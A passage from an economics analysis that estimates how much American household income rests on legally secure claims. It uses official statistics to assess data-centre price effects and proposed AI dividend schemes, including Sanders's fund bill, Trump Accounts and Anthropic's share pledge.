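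Energy may not stay scarce, since robots could build solar panels and power stations. People and machines can also make more of the transformers, turbines and grid connections that limit data centres today. It is harder to make more land, although most of the Earth's surface is neither farmed nor built on. *What remains scarce after AGI* suggests that ordinary houses could be a poor investment, because much of their value comes from being close to other people, which would matter less for production. If so, rents in expensive cities might fall.

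How much the prices of the scarce inputs rise depends on whether demand for AI's work has a limit. People eat only so much, so cheaper farming eventually released land and workers for other uses. Demand for computing may have no such limit. According to *What remains scarce after AGI*, an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared, because more capable models had made each hour of computing more valuable. If this continued indefinitely, AI companies could keep raising their bids for power and land however cheap the machines became. The interview also raises the possibility that most of the wealth would end up with a few people or AI systems who always want to accumulate more and so would never stop bidding.

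### Electricity, water and land near data centres

Data centres are an early test of whether AI raises the price of essentials, and so far they have raised electricity prices modestly. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power stations compete for payments to be available when demand is high. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, nearly two thirds of the total cost, to existing and planned data centres. In the next auction, a year later, the price reached $329, a ceiling that PJM had introduced after Pennsylvania's governor complained.

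These payments make up only part of a household's bill. PJM expected the second auction to raise some customers' bills by 1% to 5%, far less than the fourfold increase in the example. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand for electricity grew quickly tended to have smaller price rises, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. The two findings are compatible because new customers reduce everyone's bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once it runs short.

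Lichtenberg reports that in Politico polls, the proportion of Americans who believe data centres raise electricity bills rose from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. These polls are evidence about politics more than about prices, since few people can tell how much data centres add to their bill. Water could become a similar dispute. Fortune cites a projection that direct water use by American data centres will at least double by 2028, with many of the new centres in areas already short of water.

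Price differences are largest for land. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's greatest concentration of data centres, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre for sites, while American cropland averaged $5,830 an acre in 2025. Home builders cannot match such offers. But the sites are valuable because they have power and fibre-optic connections, which most fields lack. Data centres also occupy too little land to affect the price of food.

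Because the effects are local, analysts should use the prices of food, housing and energy where the household lives. A family in Loudoun County that receives $30,000 a year from a national fund might find that this income covers less of its basket, even while average coverage improves nationally. The family may also own none of the companies that are bidding against it.

Residents have so far been able to resist data centres. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people have lost this kind of power by the time solar panels cover the fields.

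## Estimating the measure from existing statistics

Official figures are enough for a rough estimate of the secure-claim share and secure coverage in the United States. The estimate starts with personal income, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports in *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026) as $26.5 trillion a year, of which 60.5% was net earnings, 20.2% property income and 19.3% transfers.

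Net earnings are pay and benefits plus the income of the self-employed, minus contributions to social insurance. They are easy to confuse with the 61% figure for 2024 in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy*, which covers only employees and does not deduct these contributions. The self-employed received 8% of personal income. Some of that is a return on capital they own, such as a shop or a dental practice, but BEA does not report that part separately, so all of it is included in earnings in the table.

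| Line of personal income | $ billion | Share | Legal class | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net earnings | 16,043 | 60.5% | None | No | No |
| Dividends | 2,263 | 8.5% | Owned assets, pooled funds, pension plans | Yes | Yes |
| Interest | 1,985 | 7.5% | The same | Yes | Yes |
| Rent | 1,113 | 4.2% | Owned assets | Yes | Yes |
| Social Security | 1,575 | 5.9% | Statutory entitlement | No | Yes |
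| Medicare | 1,280 | 4.8% | Statutory entitlement | No | Yes |
| Medicaid | 1,083 | 4.1% | Statutory entitlement | No | Yes |
| Veterans' and unemployment benefits | 348 | 1.3% | Statutory entitlement | No | Yes |
| Other government benefits | 695 | 2.6% | Mixed | No | No |
| Payments from businesses | 127 | 0.5% | Mostly legal settlements | No | No |

This first pass gives a strict share of 20.2% and a broad share of 36.4%. Both need correcting.

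Food benefits are in the mixed line. By the figures given earlier, they cost about $94 billion a year, or 0.4% of personal income. The broad share excludes them because they lapsed in the shutdown of November 2025. There is a stronger case for including Supplemental Security Income, which is in the same line. Like Medicaid, it needs appropriations, but Congress votes the first quarter's money for both a year ahead, which kept them running during that shutdown. Leaving out the whole line therefore makes the broad share slightly too low, by at most about two points.

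The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses benefit categories that are closer to the legal classes. Its report *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) separates social insurance, such as Social Security, from means-tested transfers, such as food benefits. CBO counted the pandemic's extra unemployment benefits as means-tested transfers because they had no dedicated tax and did not depend on contributions. Because Social Security has a dedicated tax, Congress also does not have to vote on its benefits each year.

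Public dividends have to be reclassified by hand to count as property income. BEA's *County Personal Income* (2026) lists Alaska's dividend among government transfers, alongside disaster relief. According to ArcticStat (2023), a database on Arctic economies, property income made up 17.0% of Alaskans' personal income in 2022 and transfers made up 20.5%. The dividend, about $2.1 billion that year, was 4.2% of personal income. Shapiro's Economic Agency Index would count it as property, which would raise the property share to 21.1%. But Alaska's legislature sets the amount every year, so BEA's treatment of the dividend as a transfer happens to match its legal status.

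### Income that people cannot spend

Medicare, the federal health insurance for old and disabled people, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, make up 46% of all transfers. The money goes to hospitals and doctors, so households can't spend it on rent. It is better to exclude medical benefits from income and include only the household's own spending on care in its basket. Without the two programmes, the national strict share rises to 22.2% and the broad share falls to 30.2%.

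The correction matters most for poor households. CBO finds that Medicaid and a related programme for children were worth 9% of the lowest-income fifth's income before transfers and taxes in 1979, and 48% in 2022. BEA (2026) calculates that between 2000 and 2024 real personal income generally grew faster in the lower tenths of the distribution, although the top tenth also did well. Some of the growth at the bottom was probably medical care, which is valuable to someone who is ill but doesn't help a household buy food.

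Rent has a similar problem, because BEA's rental income includes the imputed rent of people who live in their own homes. Removing all rental income would lower the strict share from 20.2% to 16.7%, but the true correction is smaller because some of that income is rent that tenants pay to landlords. BEA separates the two kinds for states but not for counties.

Pension plans are harder to handle because BEA credits members with the interest and dividends their plan earns, and does not count the pension again when the plan pays it. If a 40-year-old has $100,000 in a plan that earns $4,000, BEA records $4,000 of property income, though she may be unable to withdraw any of it for twenty years. For a retired teacher who receives $30,000 a year from a similar plan, BEA records only what the plan earned on his behalf. A household estimate should count the pension he receives, classify it by the law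 that governs it, and leave out the credited income, since including both would count some of the money twice.

Capital gains present the opposite problem, because personal income excludes them while CBO includes gains realised by selling assets. This measure should exclude them, since otherwise a family would look most secure in the year it sold its shares. They also make top incomes volatile. CBO attributes much of the fall in the top fifth's income in 2022 to a drop in gains from the previous year's record.

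A single legal settlement can distort a state's figures. Hawaii's transfer receipts fell by about 30% in one quarter in early 2026, though no legislature had cut them, after an electric utility compensated victims of the 2023 Maui wildfire at the end of 2025. BEA (2026) reported the fall as 75.7% because it states such changes at an annual rate, as if the quarter's fall had continued for a year.

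Revisions can look like growth too. In September 2026 BEA began publishing revised figures for early 2021 to early 2026, as announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), so the table above is already out of date. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a page of republished BEA data, shows income from assets rising by $415 billion in the third quarter, to $4,719 billion, and attributes this to high interest rates and dividends. Most of the increase more likely comes from the revision. Total personal income was $27,115 billion in July by the old figures in FRED's *Personal Income* and $27,627 billion in August by the new ones, a difference several times the usual monthly rise. If the new asset figure is right, the property share is now about a percentage point higher than in December, mostly because statisticians have better data.

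### Regions that live on outside money

In *Financial and Transfer Income as Components of the Regional Economic Base*, sociologist Robert Manduca (2025) uses the same accounts to compare how money enters different regions. A region's economic base is the income it receives from outside, which then supports local shops and tradespeople. Economists traditionally counted only income from industries that sell to the rest of the country. Manduca adds dividends and interest, transfers, and the pay of state and federal employees.

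Transfers made up 40.9% of the American base in 2022, financial income 26.2%, private industries that sell elsewhere 24.1%, and government pay 8.9%. In 2001 such industries were the largest part, at 36.2%. In Cape Coral, Florida, a retirement area with more than 800,000 residents, half of the base is financial income, 43% is transfers and 7% is earnings. Financial income makes up 80% of the base in Jackson, Wyoming, and private industries make up 72% in Midland, Texas.

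These percentages are shares of the base, not of household income. The base leaves out the wages of Cape Coral's plumbers, waiters and most of its doctors, because their customers live nearby. Nationally, the base is just under half of all the income Manduca counts, so transfers at 40.9% of the base are roughly a fifth of income, close to BEA's figure. Using 43% in the formula for the secure-claim share would badly overstate how much of Cape Coral's household income comes from transfers.

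The base does show a risk that household figures miss. A roofer in Cape Coral may receive no transfers, yet his customers pay him out of Social Security and dividends. If Congress let benefits fall when the trust fund runs out, his wages could fall too. Manduca finds that transfers make up more than half of the base in almost 900 metropolitan areas and rural counties, with 46 million residents in total. These places tend to be poorer (the correlation with income per person is −0.76), though he warns that this does not show which causes which.

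His method also works around the missing county detail by applying each state's split between dividends, interest, rent and their imputed parts to every county in the state. This is reasonable for an average county but poor for an unusual one like Jackson's, where residents surely own a different mix of assets from other people in Wyoming.

### Who owns the assets

National totals don't show how many households have secure income, so the next step is to add ownership data. The Federal Reserve's two main sources are the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which it interviews families every three years, and the Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine that survey with national totals to give quarterly estimates for each wealth group.

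The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) contains the latest survey results. Using these results, Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that fewer than one family in five owns shares directly, and that the typical holding among those families is $30,000. At a 4% payout, that holding provides $1,200 a year, or 6% of the $20,000 basket used in the earlier examples. Many more families own shares through funds and retirement accounts.

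Age makes a large difference. The median net worth of families headed by someone aged 75 or over was $504,000 in 2025, compared with $33,000 for those under 35 and $3.6 million for the richest tenth, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Because net worth includes the home, applying a 4% yield to the full $504,000, which gives just over $20,000, would wrongly suggest full coverage. If the home accounts for $300,000, the other $204,000 yields $8,160, which covers 54% of the $15,000 basket of an owner who pays no rent.

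The survey's net worth includes retirement accounts but not the value of the promised monthly payments from a traditional pension, whereas the Distributional Financial Accounts include both. A retired teacher with a traditional pension but no savings can look poor in the survey and comfortable in the accounts. Homes and pension rights are spread much more widely than shares, so an estimate based only on shares understates the security of households in the middle of the distribution.

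Another estimate divides BEA's $2,263 billion of dividends among wealth groups in proportion to the equities they own. Using the Federal Reserve's ownership shares for early 2026 and about 171 million families, this gives roughly $290 a year to each family in the poorer half by wealth, $3,800 to each in the next 40%, and $115,000 to each in the richest 10%. These amounts are somewhat too high because BEA's dividends include those credited inside pension plans.

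### Three American families

For income by source, the most convenient table is the U.S. Treasury's *Distribution of Income by Source* (2024), which projects 2025 incomes for each tenth of families. In BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income*, the poorest fifth of households received 5.2% of personal income in 2025 and the richest fifth received 52.7%. Unlike BEA, the Treasury leaves out Medicare, Medicaid and imputed rent, so its figures are closer to money that a family can spend, though they do include employers' health insurance and taxes that employers pay.

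The estimate rests on seven assumptions.

1. There are 171 million families, since the population is 342 million and the Treasury's average family has two people.
2. The Treasury's projection, made in June 2024, was accurate.
3. All capital income is secure, including realised gains, which the table does not separate.
4. All transfers are statutory entitlements except $94 billion of food benefits, which go to the poorest four tenths.
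5. Taxes take nothing from the bottom half, 10% of every source from the middle fifth and 25% from the top tenth.
6. Every family's basket costs $20,000.
7. Families have no debts or investment losses.

| Average family | Bottom half | Middle fifth | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | $37,800 | $76,300 | $603,400 |
| Capital income | $1,300 | $4,500 | $206,800 |
| Transfers | $9,800 | $16,700 | $14,900 |
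| Strict secure-claim share | 4% | 6% | 34% |
| Broad secure-claim share | 27% | 28% | 37% |
| Strict secure coverage | 7% | 20% | 776% |
| Broad secure coverage | 50% | 95% | 831% |

The broad shares are surprisingly similar. But without wages and food benefits, the average family in the bottom half could pay for half of its basket, while the average family in the top tenth could pay for more than eight baskets.

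The averages make families in the middle fifth look better covered than many of them are. Most of the group's transfers are Social Security, which goes mainly to retired people. If 40% of these families received all the transfers, each would get about $42,000 and the rest would get none. Few families therefore have coverage close to the average of 95%. Counting the families below 100% accurately would require survey records for each family.

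Changing the assumptions changes the figures but not their order. With a $30,000 basket, every coverage figure falls by a third, which takes the middle fifth's broad coverage to 64%. Counting only what the Treasury calls normal capital income, roughly the ordinary return on savings, lowers strict coverage to 4%, 13% and 398%. Investment losses matter most at the bottom. Families in the bottom half had $114 billion of capital income but $92 billion of losses, and subtracting the losses leaves about $250 a family, or 1% of the basket. The Treasury does not state in its notes whether it counts private pensions as labour or capital income. If it counts them as labour income, strict coverage is too low for retired people whose pensions are protected by contract.

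Debt would lower coverage further for many families. CBS News, citing the Federal Reserve's survey, reports that about 20% of households were behind on repayments in 2025, up seven percentage points from 2022, and that one family in twelve spent roughly 40% or more of its income on debt.

The table implies capital income of about $175 for a family in the lowest tenth. As an independent check, a government survey of household spending, reported in FRED's *Income Before Taxes*, found $146 of property income in the lowest tenth in 2024. By either figure, these households have almost no income from assets.

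A better estimate would also replace the flat $20,000. The best official substitute is probably the set of thresholds used in the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, because they are based on spending on food, clothing, housing and utilities. They also vary with local housing costs and differ for renters, owners with a mortgage and owners without one. They leave out medical care, which would have to be added.

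### Changed amounts, changed law and changed prices

The share can rise because wages fall, so a report of a change over time should state its causes. Let A₀ and A₁ be secure income in the first and last year, and B₀ and B₁ the cost of the basket. Let A* be what secure income would have been in the last year under the first year's law. The change in secure coverage then splits into three parts, in a method constructed here:

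changed amounts = (A* − A₀) / B₀

changed law = (A₁ − A*) / B₀

changed prices = A₁ / B₁ − A₁ / B₀

Suppose a couple has $40,000 in wages, $12,000 from Social Security and $3,000 in dividends, and needs a basket that costs $20,000. Five years later, their wages have halved to $20,000, their dividends have grown to $3,500 and the basket costs $25,000. Their Social Security would have grown to $13,500, but Congress has held it to $12,500. Their broad secure-claim share has risen from 27% to 44%, while their broad coverage has fallen from 75% to 64%.

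Larger payments raised coverage by 10 points, but the new law lowered it by 5 and higher prices lowered it by 16, for a net fall of 11. Wages don't enter this calculation because they were never secure. The share rose by 17 points, mostly because wages were lost. If wages had stayed at $40,000 and secure income had still grown, the share would have been 29%. Growth in secure income therefore accounts for a little over one point of the rise, and the lost wages account for the other 16.

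The order affects the size of each term. If prices came first, the law would account for 4 points instead of 5, because each lost dollar would be a smaller fraction of a more expensive basket. Analysts should use one order throughout. The law term also has to include changes of legal class. If voters wrote the couple's pension into the constitution, strict secure income would rise by $12,500, even though no one would receive more money.

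A* is the hard part to estimate, because nobody observes what people would have received under a law no longer in force. CBO's figures for 2022 come close to showing it. After inflation, average income before transfers and taxes grew for every group except the top fifth, but income after transfers and taxes fell for every group, including the top fifth. For the lowest fifth, CBO links the fall to the end of temporary pandemic policies. CBO also estimates the effects of new laws in advance. Its *Distribution of Federal Taxes* reports that the 2025 budget law will reduce resources for households towards the bottom and increase them in the middle and at the top.

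The change in total transfers can be a poor guide to how much more households can spend. According to BEA, transfers rose by $206 billion at an annual rate between May and December 2025, but very little of the increase was money that an ordinary family could spend. Medicare and Medicaid accounted for 80% of the rise, and payments from businesses, mainly the Maui settlement, for another 13%. Social Security accounted for 9%, while the mixed category that includes food benefits shrank.

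The estimate needs current prices. In the year to September 2026, wages and salaries rose by 3.1% and consumer prices by 3.7%, according to Scripps News' *Americans are getting poorer despite bigger paychecks, goverment data shows*. If the price of the basket rose as fast as consumer prices overall, coverage fell by 3.6% for a household whose secure income stayed the same. In June, BEA (2026) published price indexes for each tenth of the income distribution, which fit poor households better than a national average does. These indexes cover everything those households buy, so they only approximate the price of essentials.

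### Other countries

Outside the United States the arithmetic stays the same, but the income lines and the law change. International accounting rules exclude public health care from households' disposable income and count it only in a separate "adjusted" version. America's transfers therefore look larger beside Britain's than they would if both countries counted medical care the same way. BEA publishes a version of its income distribution that follows guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and is better for international comparisons. The European Central Bank runs a survey of household finances, similar to the Federal Reserve's, that covers ownership in the euro area.

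The legal classes have to be determined separately for each country. Germany's basic benefit counts towards the strict share up to the guaranteed minimum, while Supplemental Security Income in the United States counts only towards the broad share. National accounts would record both as cash benefits for people in need. Pensions need the most care. Manduca cites research in which they are the largest part of the regional economic base in France and in the Brazilian state of Bahia, so a mistake about their legal status would distort the whole estimate.

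Norway shows why a large public fund should not be counted directly as secure household income. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each resident. By convention the government spends about 3% of it a year, which is over $10,000 a person. But that money goes into the national budget, and parliament decides each year how much to withdraw and what to spend it on. No Norwegian receives a dividend or owns a unit. Households benefit because the state pays for most medical care, schooling and other services. A Norwegian may therefore need less cash than an American, and coverage will reflect this if the basket contains only what she pays for herself.

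## What proposed AI dividends would do to household security

Americans would own no units in the largest AI fund now before Congress, just as Norwegians own none in their national fund. This section shows what that plan and competing ones would do for a parent and child with the same finances as in an earlier example. They receive $6,000 a year from shares and $24,000 in grants that the legislature approves every year, and their essential basket costs $20,000. Their strict secure-claim share is 20% and their strict secure coverage is 30%.

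### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. Sanders's office estimates in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of 342 million people.

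Under the bill, a trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, although the press release promises the public "a direct ownership stake". The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, and Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. Congress could pay each person $1,000, $300 or nothing, and nobody could sue for the difference. The payment would therefore depend on a yearly appropriation, as Alaska's dividend does. The parent and child would receive about $2,000, which would lower their secure-claim share to 19% and leave their secure coverage at 30%.

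The source of the cash is also unclear. Fortune (2026) says the $1,000 would come from an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies, but in the bill 5% is the amount that Congress may draw, not an amount that companies must pay. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mostly from company dividends. Fast-growing technology companies tend to pay small dividends or none. If the AI companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 a person. With half of the votes, the fund could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

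Existing shareholders would lose about half the value of their AI shares, because the government would pay nothing for the new shares it receives. Many households own AI shares through index funds. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reports that a few large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Suppose the parent's $6,000 comes from a $150,000 index fund with 40% invested in these companies. If all of their business counted as AI, the fund would lose a fifth of its value and pay $4,800. The household would still be about $800 a year better off, but its secure-claim share would fall to 16% and its secure coverage to 24%. The real loss would be smaller, because the bill makes companies split off their other businesses and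 taxes only the AI part.

Giving the same shares directly to residents would leave each person with about $20,500 of stock. If it paid 5% a year, the parent and child would have the same extra $2,000 a year, but their secure-claim share would be 25% and their secure coverage 40%, before any loss on the shares they already owned.

The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and it had no cosponsors in June. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality. The legal protection that makes shares a secure claim also makes it harder for the state to acquire them for the public. If a court treated the levy as a taking of property rather than a tax, the government might have to pay for what it took.

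### Accounts in children's names

In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and relatives and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies. Nobody can normally withdraw it before the year the child turns 18, and after that most early withdrawals carry a tax penalty.

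The child owns the account, so it counts as a restricted personal account and a secure claim. Congress could stop deposits for later children or change the withdrawal rules, but it could not end an existing claim by leaving it out of a budget.

The amounts are small for families that cannot save. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A 4% annual payout from that would be $96, or half a per cent of the basket. A child whose relatives added the maximum every year would have about $143,000, and the same payout rate would cover 29% of the basket. So the accounts would most help children whose families already own assets.

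The Treasury issued a notice in September 2026 on automatically enrolling up to 60 million children in accounts, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Elon Musk has promised to give every child in America one share of SpaceX next year. The administration is divided over how to use any larger stake in AI. Fortune reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours putting AI shares into the children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund. Both designs could distribute the same shares and income, but only Bessent's would give children a claim that would remain if the budget changed.

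### What the AI companies have offered

Sanders's bill cites OpenAI as a supporter of the general idea because the company has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". That stake could be a registered unit that a citizen owns, or only an interest in the fund's performance, like the one every Norwegian already has in Norway's fund. A 4% annual payout would provide about $117 per person for every $1 trillion in the fund.

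The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that a government stake in OpenAI is also under discussion, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested other AI companies follow. President Trump has discussed such voluntary stakes, but the White House had published no details by July. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. Shared equally, that is $175 of stock for each American, which would provide $7 a year at a 4% return.

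Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the most specific corporate pledge. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. In October the company had not explained the baseline or how it would count the rises, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. If the company's value tripled from the baseline, the fund's stake could reach 13% if every 50% rise is measured from the baseline, or 9% if each is measured from the value at the previous rise.

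A company that Anthropic wholly owns would hold these shares. It might pay money directly to "specific populations", but nobody has a right to a payment. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market flotation, a trust elects a majority of the parent company's directors, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Possible recipients have no say unless they own shares.

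The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading on 19 November 2026. Five per cent of that is about $87 billion, and paying out 4% of this sum each year would give every American $10. The same money could instead give $3,500 a year to each of a million people who had lost their jobs, which would help them a great deal but would still be charity.

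The table applies each plan to the parent and child, whose secure-claim share starts at 20% and whose coverage starts at 30%. It excludes any loss on the shares they already own.

| Plan | Who holds title | Who can stop payment | Yearly sum per person | Legal class | Strict share | Strict coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | A Treasury trust fund | Congress, in any year's budget | $1,023 | Yearly appropriation | 19% | 30% |
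| Trump Account, $1,000 deposit only | The child | Nobody by an ordinary budget vote | $96 from age 18 | Restricted personal account | 20% | 30% |
| Public wealth fund of $1 trillion | The state, or residents with units | Depends on the law | $117 | Yearly appropriation to pooled fund | 20–21% | 30–31% |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic | $10, if shared equally | Charity | 20% | 30% |

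None of these plans would come close to paying for the basket. Only Sanders's would noticeably raise the household's income, and none of that added income would be secure.

### The same incomes with different owners

The difference between Sanders's fund and a direct gift of shares is an example of a general result. Growiec and colleagues show that a tax on capital income, paid out equally as a basic income, can produce the same distribution of after-tax income as universal basic capital. If k is the capital a household starts with, k̄ the average across all households and r the yearly return, its income is

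income = (1 − τ) × r × k + τ × r × k̄

The sum is the same under a tax and under universal basic capital. With a tax, τ is the rate and the last term is the basic income. With universal basic capital, τ is the fraction of everyone's capital that the state redistributes in equal parts, and the last term is the return on the household's new shares.

In the earlier example, ten households own shares that pay $20,000 a year on average but only $440 to each of the poorest five. With τ at 50%, either policy takes half of what each household had and gives each one $10,000. The secure-claim shares below assume that an ordinary law provides the basic income, so the strict measure excludes it.

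| Households | Income under either policy | Strict share with basic income | Strict share with basic capital | Strict coverage with basic income | Strict coverage with basic capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest one | $97,300 | 90% | 100% | 437% | 487% |
| Next four | $12,900 | 22% | 100% | 15% | 65% |
| Poorest five | $10,220 | 2% | 100% | 1% | 51% |

The poverty rate, Gini coefficient and average income would be identical under both policies because they depend only on the incomes in the second column. The secure-claim share differs because it depends on who owns the capital. If a later legislature repealed the tax and the basic income, the poorest households would go back to $440. To undo the distribution of capital, the legislature would have to take shares from their owners. It could still tax the dividends heavily, so basic capital makes the income harder, but not impossible,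 to remove.

### Growth and the right to sell

The two policies also diverge over time, because universal basic capital grows automatically with the capital stock, while a legislature has to set the growth of a basic income. If capital income grows by 5% a year for 20 years, the $10,000 from distributed shares becomes about $26,500. A basic income fixed at $10,000 would then be 38% of that, and one that grew by 4% a year would be 83%.

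A gap of one percentage point a year is easy to overlook, and Growiec and colleagues expect that capital owners who pay the tax would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than capital income. These owners would also have an incentive to move capital abroad or understate its value. Growiec and colleagues call this speculative, but Britain's state pension fell behind wages in much the same way after 1980.

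A weakness of basic capital is that households could sell their shares, which is why Growiec and colleagues want to ban transfers of them. If each of the poorest five households in the example sold half of its new shares to the richest, their incomes would fall to $5,220 and the richest household's would rise to $122,300. Each seller would receive $125,000 if the shares were priced at a 4% yield. A sale need not be a mistake, since the money might pay for an operation or a house, but once the household had spent it, the income from those shares would be gone.

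A ban on selling the holding also has to cover borrowing against it, since a household that pledges ten years of dividends to a lender has in effect sold them. Under such a ban, the household can't raise money from the holding in an emergency, however much it is worth. Trump Accounts have this restriction only during childhood. An 18-year-old who needs rent money can cash in the account by accepting the tax and the penalty, and probably will.

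### The case for distributing shares early

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend preparing for a fall in wages with sovereign wealth funds, universal basic capital and windfall clauses, which are voluntary commitments by companies to share exceptional profits. One of their reasons is insurance. Nobody knows how far AI will advance, and a share in an AI company pays most if AI drives wages down, which is when people most need the income.

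A worker who earns $50,000 a year might receive $20,000 of AI shares today. If AI falls short of expectations and the shares drop to $5,000, she still has her wage. If AI replaces her and the shares rise tenfold, they are worth $200,000 and pay $8,000 a year at 4%, which covers 40% of the basket. A government that waited until she had lost her job would have to pay ten times as much for the same shares.

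Their other reason is that a tax on the normal return to capital, the return investors need before they will invest at all, discourages investment. If the public already owns shares, it receives that return as an owner, and the state can collect less in tax. This works best when the state buys the shares, accepts them as a gift, or takes them once from companies that already exist. Sanders calls his levy a one-time tax, but it also applies to new companies once they pass $200 million in AI sales, and to shares that companies issue later. An investor who puts $100 million into a start-up that could be worth $150 million would expect to keep only $75 million, and so would not invest.

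Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes once wages lose their importance. An ordinary majority could cut the transfers these taxes fund. Unless essentials were exempt, a 20% tax would also raise the cost of the parent and child's basket from $20,000 to $24,000, reducing their secure coverage from 30% to 25%.

### When a transfer is called a dividend

If analysts classify payments by name, a government could raise a household's measured secure-claim share by renaming a payment. Suppose the legislature renames $10,000 of the parent and child's grants an "AI dividend" and pays it through a fund, but still votes on the amount every year. An analyst who counts all dividends as secure would report a secure-claim share of 53% instead of 20% and coverage of 80% instead of 30%, although the household would have the same income and the same risk of losing it.

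This can happen without any intention to mislead. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to cap the production of computing power and robots, sell permits to build them, and distribute the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". They point out that this is equivalent to a capital tax plus a basic income, because a small group still owns the computers and robots. Sanders's press release says the bill would "guarantee" that the gains from AI improve everyone's life, but the bill leaves Congress to decide on the payments.

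Applying the five classification questions to the law is enough to classify a payment correctly. A few more specific questions help when a payment has recently changed its name or form.

1. If the programme closed tomorrow, what would each recipient still own?
2. Does the money reach recipients without a new vote or a decision by a board?
3. If a payment did not arrive, what amount could a recipient sue for?
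4. Who can cancel the units, or set the price at which the state buys them back?
5. Which of these answers changed when the payment got its new name?
6. Did another benefit shrink by a similar amount?

Recipients of Sanders's dividend would own nothing if the fund closed, and they could not sue for the money if Congress paid no dividend. A child with a Trump Account would still have the account. The question about cancelling units is meant for schemes that give residents certificates but little else, because a certificate provides no real security if a minister can redeem every unit for one dollar.

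Asking whether other benefits will be cut shows whether a dividend would raise a household's total income. Suppose the state gives the parent and child real shares that pay $5,000 a year and cuts their grants by $5,000. Their secure-claim share rises from 20% to 37%, and their secure coverage from 30% to 55%. Both gains are real because the household now owns the shares, but it has no more to spend than before, so a government would be wrong to advertise the shares as extra income.

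### Risky shares and political owners

A fund that holds only AI shares could lose much of its value in a crash. The Congressional Research Service compares the present investment boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, which ended in steep market falls. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. A fall of that size would reduce Sanders's payment from $1,023 to about $225. The fund would own half of every company and so bear half of any loss, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear losses. Because the bill separates AI from other businesses, the steadier profits of those businesses would not protect the fund.

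This risk is easier to accept for people who still have wages. For the worker who earns $50,000, AI shares are insurance against losing her job to AI, so she doesn't need them to pay out while she keeps it. The argument is weaker if a crash causes a recession and she loses her job anyway. Someone who already lives on the shares would go hungry after a 78% fall. People would therefore need to move from AI shares into a wider mix of assets as their wages disappeared. A strict ban on transfers would prevent this unless a fund did it for them.

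Shares in AI developers may also be a poor long-term investment. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, AI software's share of income may rise sharply at first but eventually falls towards zero, because software is easy to copy while computers and robots remain scarce. The owners of the machines then receive nearly all income. Sanders's fund would hold shares in makers of AI hardware and robots as well as in AI developers, whereas Anthropic's fund would start with shares in a single developer.

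Critics also object to the government owning shares in AI companies. American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, warns that this would protect established companies and hinder innovation. Axios notes that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which is sympathetic to the bill, cautions that the public would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset", because its income would depend on companies that displace workers and burn fossil fuels.

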